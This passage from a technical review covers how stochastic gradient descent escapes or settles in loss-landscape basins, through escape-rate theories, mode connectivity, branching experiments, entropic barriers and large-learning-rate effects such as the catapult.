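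Xie and colleagues simulated each escape 100 times on a ten-dimensional test function with several minima and on fully connected networks with layers of 10 units, trained on four small datasets. They rescaled all the parameters by a common factor to change the sharpness without changing the barrier height. The logarithm of the escape rate varied linearly with the batch size, the inverse learning rate and the inverse sharpness, as the formula predicts. When they injected equal noise in all directions, the preference for flat minima was much weaker.

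The derivation is weak between the minimum and the saddle, where the curvature changes from positive to negative. Where the curvature is zero, the approximation would give no noise. The theorem avoids this problem by using only the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle and putting the rest into s, which nobody can know in advance. The straight lines support the exponential dependence on B/η and on sharpness, but they do not show that the theory can predict an escape time from scratch.

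### Noise shrinks as the loss falls

For squared error, the gradient of one example is its error times the gradient of the network's output, so examples the network fits well contribute little noise. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, assume that the size of the errors is unrelated to the size of the output gradients. The noise covariance near a minimum is then about (2L/B) times the Hessian, where L is the current loss and B is the batch size, so the noise grows as the loss rises.

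Mori and colleagues simplify the problem by changing the clock. If time runs at a speed proportional to the loss, the noise has constant strength again, but the particle moves on the landscape of log L instead of L. The barrier is then log L(saddle) − log L(minimum), which depends on the ratio of the two losses. The resulting escape rate is proportional to

[ L(saddle) / L(minimum) ]^(−φ), with φ = B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2.

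Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, and n is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the curvature at the minimum is clearly above zero.

Suppose two minima each have a barrier of 0.1, but one has a loss of 0.1 and the other a loss of 1.0. The losses at their saddles are 0.2 and 1.1, so the ratios of saddle loss to minimum loss are 2 and 1.1. If φ is 10, as it is for a batch size of 10, ηh = 1 and n = 2, the escape times are proportional to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, and SGD takes about 400 times longer to leave the lower minimum. Kramers' formula with a fixed temperature would give both minima the same escape time if their curvatures matched. At a minimum with a loss of exactly zero there is no noise, so SGD never leaves.

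This law is a power law only in the ratio of losses. Huang and Deng describe it as a power-law dependence on the learning rate, but the learning rate is in the exponent, so for a fixed ratio the time still grows exponentially with B/η, as in Xie and colleagues' formula. The two theories differ in how the time depends on the height of the barrier. Xie and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish between them because they varied the sharpness, batch size and learning rate but kept the loss values fixed.

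The formula also implies that a minimum with too many steep directions is unstable, because the exponent φ becomes negative when n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1). With the numbers above, this threshold is 22.

Mori and colleagues tested the steps of the argument separately. In a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, the strength of the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on, when the output gradients were still changing. To test the escape law, they trained a network with 10 hidden units to tell even digits from odd ones until the loss levelled off at about 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and measured how long the loss took to rise past various thresholds, averaged over 100 runs, and found that these times followed a power law.

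The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the test involved crossing thresholds rather than barriers, and there might be no saddle near those thresholds. Mori and colleagues measured h as 95.6, but they chose n = 9 because it fitted, and the measured eigenvalues only suggested that n was about 10. The test supports the idea that the loss ratio governs how far SGD climbs, but the claim about real barriers still rests on the theory.

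### The costliest trap sets the average time

Reaching the global minimum may take several escapes. Azizian and colleagues prove that the mean number of steps to get there is approximately

e^(E/η),

where E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point but not on the learning rate. They work with the discrete steps of SGD and prove matching upper and lower bounds, both for small η. Halving the learning rate roughly squares the time, so a wait of 10,000 steps becomes one of about 100 million. If the landscape has no spurious minima, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η.

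Among the traps the run is likely to visit, the one with the highest climb out determines E, even if it is off the direct route. In their three-basin example from the first section, the run starts at height 0, and the pass to the global minimum is at height 1.59. A lower pass at 0.82 leads to the trap at −3.30, and the climb from there to the higher pass is 4.89. The exponent is therefore about three times as large as it would be for the direct climb alone.

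Azizian and colleagues ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates η, with artificial Gaussian noise of equal strength in both directions. The logarithm of the mean time was close to linear in 1/η, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). A line with the slope predicted by the theory had an R² of 0.97. The times formed two clusters, one for runs that took the direct route and one for runs that visited the trap.

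The theorem covers more than Gaussian noise, but it requires some randomness in every direction at every point. Minibatch gradient noise is a combination of the gradients of the n training examples, so it can point in at most n − 1 independent directions, and a network with more parameters than examples does not meet this condition. The theorem also requires that extreme noise be no more common than under a normal distribution, up to a constant, although an extension lets this constant grow far from the origin.

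### Jumps instead of climbs

In 2019 Umut Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large kicks are much more common than under a normal distribution. They proposed modeling it as Lévy noise with infinite variance. A particle driven by this noise leaves a basin in a single large jump rather than through many small kicks in the same direction, so its escape time depends mainly on the basin's width and hardly on its depth.

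In the two-basin function, the poor minimum lies 0.84 from the dividing line and the good one 1.15. Because these distances are similar, a run under Lévy noise would leave both basins at similar rates, whereas at temperature 0.02 Kramers' formula gives mean escape times of 13,000 and 240 million time units, respectively. Large jumps would free a run from the poor basin quickly, but they would also soon carry it out of the good one.

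Xie and colleagues dispute the evidence for Lévy noise. The 2019 measurement pooled the gradient entries of all the parameters and treated them as draws from one distribution. Because some parameters have much noisier gradients than others, the pooled entries look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each parameter is Gaussian. When Xie and colleagues measured how the noise varies from minibatch to minibatch, it looked close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16, both in a small network and in a ResNet-18 image classifier.

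The debate is still open, according to Huang and Deng. Heavy tails can also come from noise that grows with distance from the minimum. In Mori and colleagues' theory, for example, the noise is Gaussian at every point, but the time the weights spend at each loss level is proportional to a power of the loss, so distant excursions are fairly common. One explanation for heavy-tailed gradients in language models is Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. If that is right, the tails come from the text rather than the optimiser, and they could affect escape differently from Lévy noise.

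### Early hopping, then freezing

All these formulas describe escape from a minimum while the landscape around the run stays the same. Early in training, the loss is still falling fast, and the obstacles around the run change as it descends. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied this phase in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They saved checkpoints of an SGD run and continued each one with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each continuation slides to the bottom of the valley the run occupied at that checkpoint.

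Continuations from early checkpoints ended at different solutions, while those from later checkpoints ended at nearly the same one. Yang and colleagues compared the solutions by measuring how much their sets of misclassified test images overlapped, which does not depend on the order of the hidden units. They define the freezing time as the time after which all the endpoints agree. On average over 20 runs, later checkpoints led to flatter endpoints with lower test loss up to about the freezing time, after which the endpoints changed less.

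They repeated the experiment 20 times at each of many settings, with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. Raising η/B delayed freezing, with time measured as steps times learning rate, and made the final solutions flatter and more widely scattered. Average test accuracy hardly changed, which limits what we can learn from this easy task about the benefits of flatness.

Kramers' rates explain the trend in a simple model with two valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other. As training proceeds, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises, until the run stops hopping between them. Stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley at any fixed stage, but it also keeps the run hopping until a later stage, when the barrier is higher and the preference is stronger. In the model the second effect is larger, so stronger noise makes the run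 more likely to end in the flatter valley, as in the experiment.

A run can change basins early in training without climbing a barrier. In the two-basin function, a run at (0.12, 1) has a loss of about 0.755 and is heading for the poor minimum. A kick of −0.02 in x takes it across the dividing line and raises the loss by less than 0.0002. Noise can therefore change which basin a run ends up in while the loss is still high, even if it could never get the run out later. Yang and colleagues' continuations detect a change of destination but do not measure how far the run had to climb.

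### Does SGD seek flatness at all?

SGD favors flat minima in Xie and colleagues' formula and in Yang and colleagues' model because both assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study a case where this assumption can fail, deep linear networks with several outputs trained on labels that contain random errors. The best solutions form a connected set with equal loss but very different curvature, so no barrier separates them and only the noise can make SGD favor some over others.

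Their starting point is an approximation from earlier work. To first order in the learning rate, SGD behaves as if it minimises

L(θ) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the minibatch gradient).

Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore drifts to the one where the minibatch gradients fluctuate least. These fluctuations equal the curvature weighted by the label noise. If every output has the same amount of label noise and the errors are independent, the weighting makes no difference and SGD drifts to the flattest solution. If one output has much noisier labels than another, SGD reduces the curvature associated with the noisy output, even if this increases the curvature associated with the other.

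SGD can settle on a solution much sharper than the flattest one. Suppose a very deep network with two outputs is trained to copy its two inputs, and the errors in one label are σ times as large as those in the other. By Xu and colleagues' formula, SGD's solution is sharper than the flattest one by a factor of about (1 + σ)²/(4σ), which is 1 for equal noise, 3 for σ = 10 and about 25 for σ = 100. Sharpness here means the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, though the largest eigenvalue behaves similarly. The final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights, so a run gets sharper if it starts flat and flatter if it starts sharp. This could explain why observers disagree about which kind of solution SGD favors.

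In experiments with fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, on both regression and classification, more unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, so minibatch noise was the cause there. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same sharpening happens in language models, because context makes some words almost certain and leaves others very uncertain. They did not test this on a large model.

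The theory predicts which solution SGD ends at, but not how long the drift takes. With very unequal noise, the networks had not reached the predicted sharpness by the end of training. The theory also holds only for small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues think that very large ones may suppress the sharpening. Whether SGD's noise favors flat solutions therefore depends on the data, and the claim that SGD escapes sharp minima first is safest where the errors are similar across outputs.

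### Where the theory is weakest for deep networks

Kramers' formula is accurate when escape is rare, but if escape is too rare, it is unlikely to happen during a training run. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a factor of 4.9 in front of the exponential, as for the poor basin, the mean escape time exceeds the length of a million-step run once the barrier is more than about 10 times the temperature. When the barrier is only one or two times the temperature, the run hardly settles in the basin and the formula is unreliable. The formula is therefore both accurate and relevant only for a narrow range of barrier heights, and nobody knows whether the barriers in large networks fall within it.

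The theories also assume small steps. Real networks often train at the edge of stability, where a single step can carry the weights across the valley. In a linear regression by Mori and colleagues, theoretical predictions were already slightly off when the learning rate times the curvature was 1, half the stability limit. Beyond the limit, a run can leave a minimum even without noise, which Kramers' formula does not account for.

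The assumption of isolated minima is the least realistic for large networks. Kramers' formula divides by the product of all the curvatures at the minimum, and at least one of these curvatures is zero along a valley of equally good solutions. Xie et al. and Mori et al. ignore the flat directions, arguing that they contain almost no noise. Azizian et al. allow connected sets of minima, but their theorem requires noise in every direction.

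Huang and Deng cite a proof that in sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLUs, the weight settings with loss below any given value form one connected region. A path that never climbs therefore leads from every starting point to the lowest loss, and the energy barrier ΔL in the formulas is zero. Noise in such a network moves the weights along valleys, as in Xu and colleagues' model, or holds them back through entropic barriers. Escape over a barrier remains relevant for smaller networks and for losses with an added penalty such as weight decay, which can itself create traps.

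## Do real training runs change basins, or settle in one early?

Most of the runs tested settle into one basin early. In image classifiers, the order of the data stops affecting which low-loss region a run ends in after the first 1.5% to 20% of training. The weights keep moving long after that, but there is little sign that they cross barriers. The evidence for language models is thinner and comes mostly from fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a narrower task.

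### The straight line from start to finish

If a run had to escape several local minima on its way down, the landscape between its starting point and its solution would probably be bumpy. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) checks for this by computing the training loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. The loss fell smoothly along the whole line for most of the seven models, which included fully connected and convolutional image classifiers and a recurrent network trained on text.

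The convolutional network had one wide, low barrier near its starting point, perhaps because its starting weights were too large. For a generative model, the test found a poor local minimum, but the actual training run did not go near it. The line between two solutions from different random seeds could also cross a barrier.

SGD doesn't follow the straight line, so a smooth loss along that line doesn't rule out obstacles on the route that training takes. The paper's appendix therefore maps the loss surface between the line and the route. Some of the maps show a ravine that shaped the route, but none shows a local minimum or saddle point that slowed the run. All seven models performed well, so the results don't apply to runs that fail.

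### Trapping or flat ground?

Training slows down as the loss falls, possibly because the run keeps getting trapped. The particles in glass get stuck in a similar way, in a disordered arrangement that creeps ever more slowly towards lower energy. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for this behaviour in four ReLU networks with about 60,000 to 300 million weights. They trained the networks on small images at a constant learning rate, usually continuing long after the networks classified every training image correctly. They recorded the loss and how far the weights moved in the t steps after a given point in the run.

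The loss was flat at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and finally levelled off near zero. During the fall the networks aged as glasses do, meaning that the weights took longer to move a given distance the older the run was. Once the loss was near zero, the ageing stopped and the weights wandered at a rate that depended on the strength of the gradient noise. ResNet-18 is a partial exception because its runs were too short to show this last stage clearly.

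Baity-Jesi and colleagues give two reasons to think that barriers did not cause the slowdown. First, the networks reached the lowest possible loss in an ordinary run, whereas the spin glass used for comparison gets stuck at a high energy and, with as many variables as these networks have, would take exponentially long to get lower. Second, one of the four networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, which should be wide enough to remove all barriers, and it aged like the others. They concluded that runs slow down because more and more directions become flat as the loss falls.

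But when they cut that wide network to 10 hidden units, its loss levelled off well above zero, and its weights moved much as the particles of a glass do, possibly because it was trapped in a poor minimum. This fits the teacher–student experiments, in which traps were common without spare units and rare with a few of them.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, repeated such tests with thermal noise, so they could set the temperature directly. They trained fully connected networks with 4,830 to 34,522 weights to tell even digits from odd ones. After initial training with SGD, they measured the time until a tenth of the weights had moved by more than a small threshold.

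Particles in a glass rattle in a cage formed by their neighbours before they break out, so a graph of their movement has a plateau. As the glass cools, the time they take to move grows without limit. Kerr Winter and Janssen found neither effect in neural networks. Networks large enough to fit the data wandered freely at every temperature they tested and did not age, which matches the last stage in Baity-Jesi and colleagues' runs. In networks that were too small, or had weight decay, the time the weights took to move stopped depending on temperature when the noise was weak, because the slope of the landscape then moved them. These networks did age, and Kerr Winter and Janssen suspect that the networks were trapped in basins.

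Thermal noise differs from minibatch noise, and these networks are tiny, so the test is stronger evidence about the landscape than about SGD. More recently, *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) supports the idea that large parts of the landscape are flat. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for weight changes that leave a trained network's outputs unchanged on 10,000 training images. Many exist because a ReLU unit is inactive on some images, so its input weights can change in any way that affects its input only on those images. In the second and third hidden layers of small digit classifiers, 16% to 64% of all directions left the outputs unchanged as long as no unit switched on or off. In one example, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far in such directions as in random ones before the outputs changed noticeably. The flat regions appeared during training and persisted.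 With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they were only approximately flat.

### How to find a low-loss path

The low-loss paths between separately trained networks, known as mode connectivity, are further evidence of flat ground. The chain of intermediate networks, or pivots, that Draxler and colleagues use starts out on the straight line between two solutions. Each pivot p then moves repeatedly according to

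new p = p − γ[∇L(p) − (∇L(p)·τ)τ],

where γ is the step size and τ is a vector of length 1 that points along the path. The bracket contains the gradient minus its component along the path, so the pivot moves only sideways. With the full gradient, the pivots would slide down towards the two ends and leave the highest part of the path unexplored. The algorithm also spaces the pivots out again at every step.

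In a two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², for example, the line between the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) has its midpoint at (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is 0.16. The gradient there, (0.70, 0.70), is perpendicular to the line, so the bracket removes none of it. The pivot moves down to (1, 1), where the loss is zero, and the path bends towards the curve ab = 1.

In a real network, the loss between two pivots can still be high, so after each round the algorithm checks nine points in every gap and adds a pivot wherever the loss is well above the value interpolated from the neighbouring pivots. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 rounds with a falling learning rate, which took about as much compute as training the network once. In a typical case, the first four rounds cut the highest loss on the path to a fifth of its initial value.

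Paths can also be joined end to end. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.004 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.006, the joined path from A to C peaks at 0.006. Nine paths that connect ten solutions are therefore enough to give an upper limit on the lowest peak loss between each of the 45 pairs. The solutions were different, since no two ResNets or DenseNets (both deep convolutional networks) shared more than 70% of their misclassified test images.

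Timur Garipov and colleagues independently found low-loss paths in 2018, using simple shapes such as chains of line segments and smooth curves. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) write in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that later experiments were still confined to image classifiers. They found paths for a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and for a model that matches photos to captions. To connect two networks, they moved one towards the other a few layers at a time, rescaled the weights and retrained briefly after each move to bring the loss back down. The retraining worked with Adam but not with SGD. They connected only one pair of networks of each kind, so it's unclear how reliably the method works.

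### Branching a run

A low-loss path between two solutions doesn't show that a run would ever take it. Branching tests whether a run can still end in a different basin. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different random data order and different random image distortions. They then measured the linear barrier between the finished copies, using test error instead of loss, and treated anything below 2 percentage points as zero.

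Copies of a network that branched at the very start of training usually ended with a large loss barrier between them. The barrier was smaller when they branched later, and it disappeared when they branched late enough.

| Network | Training images | Branching point at which the barrier vanishes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | from the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
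| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photo collection) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

The two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, settle later when judged by training error instead of test error. ResNet-50 needs a later branching point to avoid a barrier, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the latest point tested.

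Copies that branch late also have fewer steps in which to drift apart, and that alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every copy a full-length run and restarting the learning rate schedule at the branching point. This did not change the barriers, so the result depends on the state of the network at step k.

After that step, minibatch noise no longer determines which region the run ends in. The run may not yet be in its final basin in the strict sense, because both copies could cross a ridge together, for example when large steps carry them over it. The freezing time in Yang and colleagues' digit classifiers marks a similar point.

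### One changed weight

Branched copies are trained with different noise for the rest of the run, so the experiment doesn't measure how large a disturbance it takes to separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in noise. They copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same minibatches in the same order. Any barrier between the finished networks must then come from that one change.

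For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the starting weights still produced a barrier. Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network made runs less sensitive. However, a wider network with longer warmup still had barriers after a change at the start.

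An early change this small cannot have pushed the network over a substantial barrier. It is more like the run at (0.12, 1) in the two-basin function, where a tiny nudge across the dividing line changes which basin the run ends in but barely affects the loss. The name "butterfly effect" is only a loose comparison to chaos theory. Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially.

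### Why runs don't follow the low-loss paths

Entropic barriers could explain why noisy training doesn't wander along the low-loss paths from one solution to another. Di Carlo and colleagues derive them from a valley whose floor is level but whose walls vary in steepness:

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero. The walls have curvature g(y), so the valley is narrow where g is large. Without noise, a particle on the floor stays where it is.

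With thermal noise of temperature T, x jitters around zero, and at a fixed y its variance settles at T/g(y). Whenever x is away from zero, there is also a slope in the y direction, which exerts a force of −½g′(y)x². If x jitters much faster than y changes, y feels only the average force:

−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) · d/dy [ln g(y)].

The particle therefore drifts along y towards the wider parts of the valley, as if sliding down an effective potential of (T/2) ln g(y). This is the potential for one steep direction. With n steep directions of the same curvature, it is (nT/2) ln g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues write it as T ln g(y), which is the value for two such directions.

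In the long run, the probability of finding the particle at y is proportional to exp(−potential/T) = g(y)^(−n/2). If 20 steep directions are twice as curved in the middle of a path as at its ends, a point in the middle is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times less likely than one near an end. The width of a saddle changes the escape time in Kramers' formula by the same factor.

The temperature cancels out of this probability. Noise causes the drift, so more noise makes the particle return faster, but it does not make the middle of the path any more likely. A higher temperature does make the top of an energy barrier more likely, because the factor e^(−ΔL/T) gets closer to 1.

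The derivation ignores the fact that minibatch noise is usually stronger in directions of high curvature. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, x fluctuates by about the same amount everywhere, and the average force is proportional to −g′(y), which still points towards flatter regions.

To test this in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and connected them with paths found by Draxler and colleagues' algorithm. The loss was often lower along the paths than at the ends, but the sharpness and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues both rose steeply towards the interior. The lower loss alone doesn't seem to explain the higher curvature, because the loss dropped only near the ends and then stayed about constant while the curvature kept rising.

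They then started SGD partway along a path. Ordinary SGD left the path, so they moved the network back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, because the sideways jitter needs several steps to build up. The network drifted back to the nearer end even where the loss rose slightly. It returned faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts, and the drift was stronger with Adam and with momentum.

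The experiment is good evidence that the force exists, but it does not show that an unconstrained run would return to the solution it started from. The paths may also be unrepresentative, since the algorithm finds only some of the many that exist. However, Di Carlo and colleagues saw a similar rise in curvature on the straight lines between branched copies of smaller ResNets. As the branching point moved later in training, the rise in loss on these lines soon disappeared, but the rise in curvature persisted for longer. They conclude that energy barriers matter most early in training and entropic barriers matter more later.

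Baity-Jesi and colleagues' networks wandered freely near zero loss, which seems to conflict with this confinement. Both findings can be true if the networks stayed within a wide, flat region around one solution, but neither paper tests this directly.

### Fine-tuned language models

Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining generally made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, meaning that separately fine-tuned copies were more likely to stay in the same region. Language models were less predictable. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, from three stages of its pretraining, the barriers between copies were largest after full pretraining on two of the five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text follows from another. More pretraining could also reduce stability in an OLMo model fine-tuned on maths problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the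 models had overfitted their pretraining text, but they didn't test this.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) examines how long fine-tuned models can be trained before they lose their connection. The experiments used three sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open family of language models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each copy was trained on one subject, such as maths, code or safety, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Training continued for up to five times as many steps as it took to reach the lowest loss on held-out data.

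The average linear barrier between pairs of copies grew steadily with the length of training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the usual length. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the corrections are small enough to keep the copies in the pretrained basin. This is plausible, but a barrier of 0.35 is not negligible, since it raises perplexity by about 42%. A simple average of the five copies' corrections also lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy by the longest training length. They attribute this drop to interference between the copies rather than escape from the basin, because merging methods that filter out small or conflicting changes did better with long training.

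Their result covers one model family and one LoRA setting. Fine-tuning all the weights gives the copies much more freedom to separate, so the barriers could be higher.

### Matching the units of two models

Separately trained networks can look further apart than they are because their units come in different orders. If network A's first hidden unit detects vertical edges and its second detects horizontal ones, while network B has them in the reverse order, averaging the weights blends the two detectors and ruins both. Swapping B's two units and their connections before averaging leaves B's outputs unchanged and makes the average work. Transformers can also be transformed in other ways without changing their outputs, such as by reordering attention heads or rotating the coordinates in which layers pass information to each other.

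Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, searched for transformations that lower the barrier between two separately trained models without changing what either computes. The simplest method, weight matching, makes the two models' weights as similar as possible. Learned matching starts from that result and adjusts the transformation to reduce the loss along the line between the models. Li and Shen transform both models, whereas earlier work transformed one. The table gives the linear barriers for pairs of Pythia language models.

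| Parameters | No matching | Weight matching | Earlier learned matching | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely lowered the barrier, and slightly raised it for the two largest models, whereas learned matching removed most of it. The barrier also stayed low for 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models but was much higher for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, the starting weights or the course of training could explain the difference.

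In the butterfly experiments, Kwok and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned different functions, because matching units by their weights or by their activity didn't shrink the barriers. They acknowledged that a better method might still find a match. Learned matching would be a stronger test of their conclusion, since it succeeded on transformers where weight matching failed.

A low barrier after matching does not mean that training could have crossed from one solution to the other. In the two-weight network, flipping both signs turns the solution (−1, −1) into (1, 1) without changing the function, so the barrier disappears after matching. But a run that has settled at (−1, −1) still has to climb to a loss of ½ to reach (1, 1).

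## What does a large learning rate do that a small one cannot?

A large learning rate stops a run from settling at sharply curved minima where a small one could settle. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, however deep the minimum is and even without minibatch noise. In image classifiers, the learning rate also affects which basin a run ends in, but only a narrow range of rates leads to the best basins.

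### The stability limit

Near a minimum or saddle point, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement x along a principal direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. At a minimum, x shrinks without changing sign if ηh is below 1. If ηh is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away.

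Suppose two basins have curvatures of 50 and 5, and the learning rate η is 0.1. In the sharper basin, each step multiplies the displacement x from the minimum by −4, so a run that starts a millionth away is about 1 away after 10 steps. In the flatter basin, each step halves x and the run settles. Any learning rate between 0.04 and 0.4 also makes runs move away from the sharper minimum and lets them settle in the flatter basin.

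The height of the wall has little effect on how quickly a large learning rate takes a run out of the sharper basin. The loss there rises as 25x², so a wall of height 1 has its top at x = 0.2 and a wall of height 100 has its top at x = 2. Starting from x = 0.001, the run gets over the low wall in 4 steps and the high one in 6. By contrast, a run that relies on noise at a temperature of 0.02 takes about 150 times longer to climb a wall of height 0.2 than one of height 0.1.

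The limit favours flat minima, which may not have low loss. In the two-basin function from the first section, the good minimum has a sharpness of 2.29 and the poor one 1.68. With η = 1, a run can settle at the poor minimum but not at the good one.

A run that cannot rest at a minimum may still stay in its basin, like the run in the first section that bounces between x = −1.19 and x = −0.80 at η = 1. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* gives a formula for the size of such a bounce when η is just above the limit. With one parameter, the half-width a satisfies

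a² = (2/η − h)/Q, where Q = L⁗/6 − (L‴)²/(2h),

and L‴ and L⁗ are the third and fourth derivatives of the loss at the minimum. Here Q is about −7.6, so a is about 0.19, which matches the simulation. If Q is positive, no small bounce exists just above the limit, and the run moves farther away.

Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, proved that under certain conditions, gradient descent with a large learning rate leaves a sharp minimum and reaches the global one. The sharp region must be surrounded by a region of lower curvature that slopes towards the global minimum, and it must be far enough from that minimum. If the surrounding curvature is 5 in every direction and the curvature in the sharp region is 50, the theorem covers learning rates between 0.04 and 0.2. With these rates, gradient descent from a random start reaches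 the global minimum with probability 1, while with a small learning rate it has a positive probability of ending at the sharp one.

Large steps can also jump over a small region without landing in it. Mohtashami and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability of this, which rises with the learning rate and falls with the size of the region. Gradient flow moves continuously, so it cannot jump over anything.

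### The catapult

A run that starts where the sharpness is above the limit does not have to diverge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out what happens in a linear network with one hidden layer of n units. The simplest case has one training input, equal to 1, and a target of 0. The output is z = (u·v)/√n, where u and v are the lists of input and output weights, and the loss is z²/2. Let λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n, which equals the sharpness at any solution. One step of gradient descent then gives exactly

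new z = (1 − ηλ + η²z²/n) · z,

new λ = λ + (ηz²/n) · (ηλ − 4).

While z is much smaller than √n, the terms divided by n are negligible, so λ stays constant and each step multiplies z by 1 − ηλ, as in the stability rule. If ηλ is above 2, z grows until z² is comparable to n and λ starts to change. As long as ηλ is below 4, the last bracket in the second equation is negative, so λ falls. The weights shrink too, because λ is proportional to the sum of their squares. Once λ is below 2/η, z also shrinks and training continues normally.

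The table follows a run with n = 1,000 and η = 1.5, for which the limit 2/η is 1.33.

| Step | Output z | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −7.8 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

The loss rises to about 370 times its starting value before it falls, and λ ends near 0.12. With a small learning rate, λ would have stayed close to 2. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. It lasts for a number of steps proportional to log n, because z has to grow to about √n. The catapult requires a learning rate between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. Above that range, λ grows along with the output and the run diverges.

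In this model, the catapult moves the run from a steep part of a valley to a flatter part of the same valley, without crossing into another basin. The solutions form one connected valley because they all satisfy u·v = 0, and shrinking all the weights of any solution towards zero keeps the loss at zero.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested the predicted range on real networks, trained with squared error and SGD without momentum. They measured λ as the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The lower limit 2/λ₀ was 6.25 for a fully connected digit classifier and 0.18 for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below this limit, λ stayed constant early in training, while at higher rates the loss rose for fewer than 10 steps, after which λ fell below 2/η. ReLU networks could be trained at learning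 rates up to about 12/λ₀, and the theory, which predicts a limit of 4/λ₀, does not explain this.

When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained networks for a fixed number of steps, the most accurate ones always came from learning rates above 2/λ₀. This comparison favours large rates, because a network trained at a very small rate barely moves from its starting point. When they instead gave every run the same value of η times the number of steps, and finished every run at the same small rate, the Wide ResNet still did best at rates above 2/λ₀. A plainer convolutional network did about equally well at all stable rates, and its accuracy was unrelated to the measured curvature.

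*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also found a catapult effect in deep linear networks trained on two classification losses, the logistic and the exponential. The effect depended on how separable the two classes were. Training again ended at a flatter minimum.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

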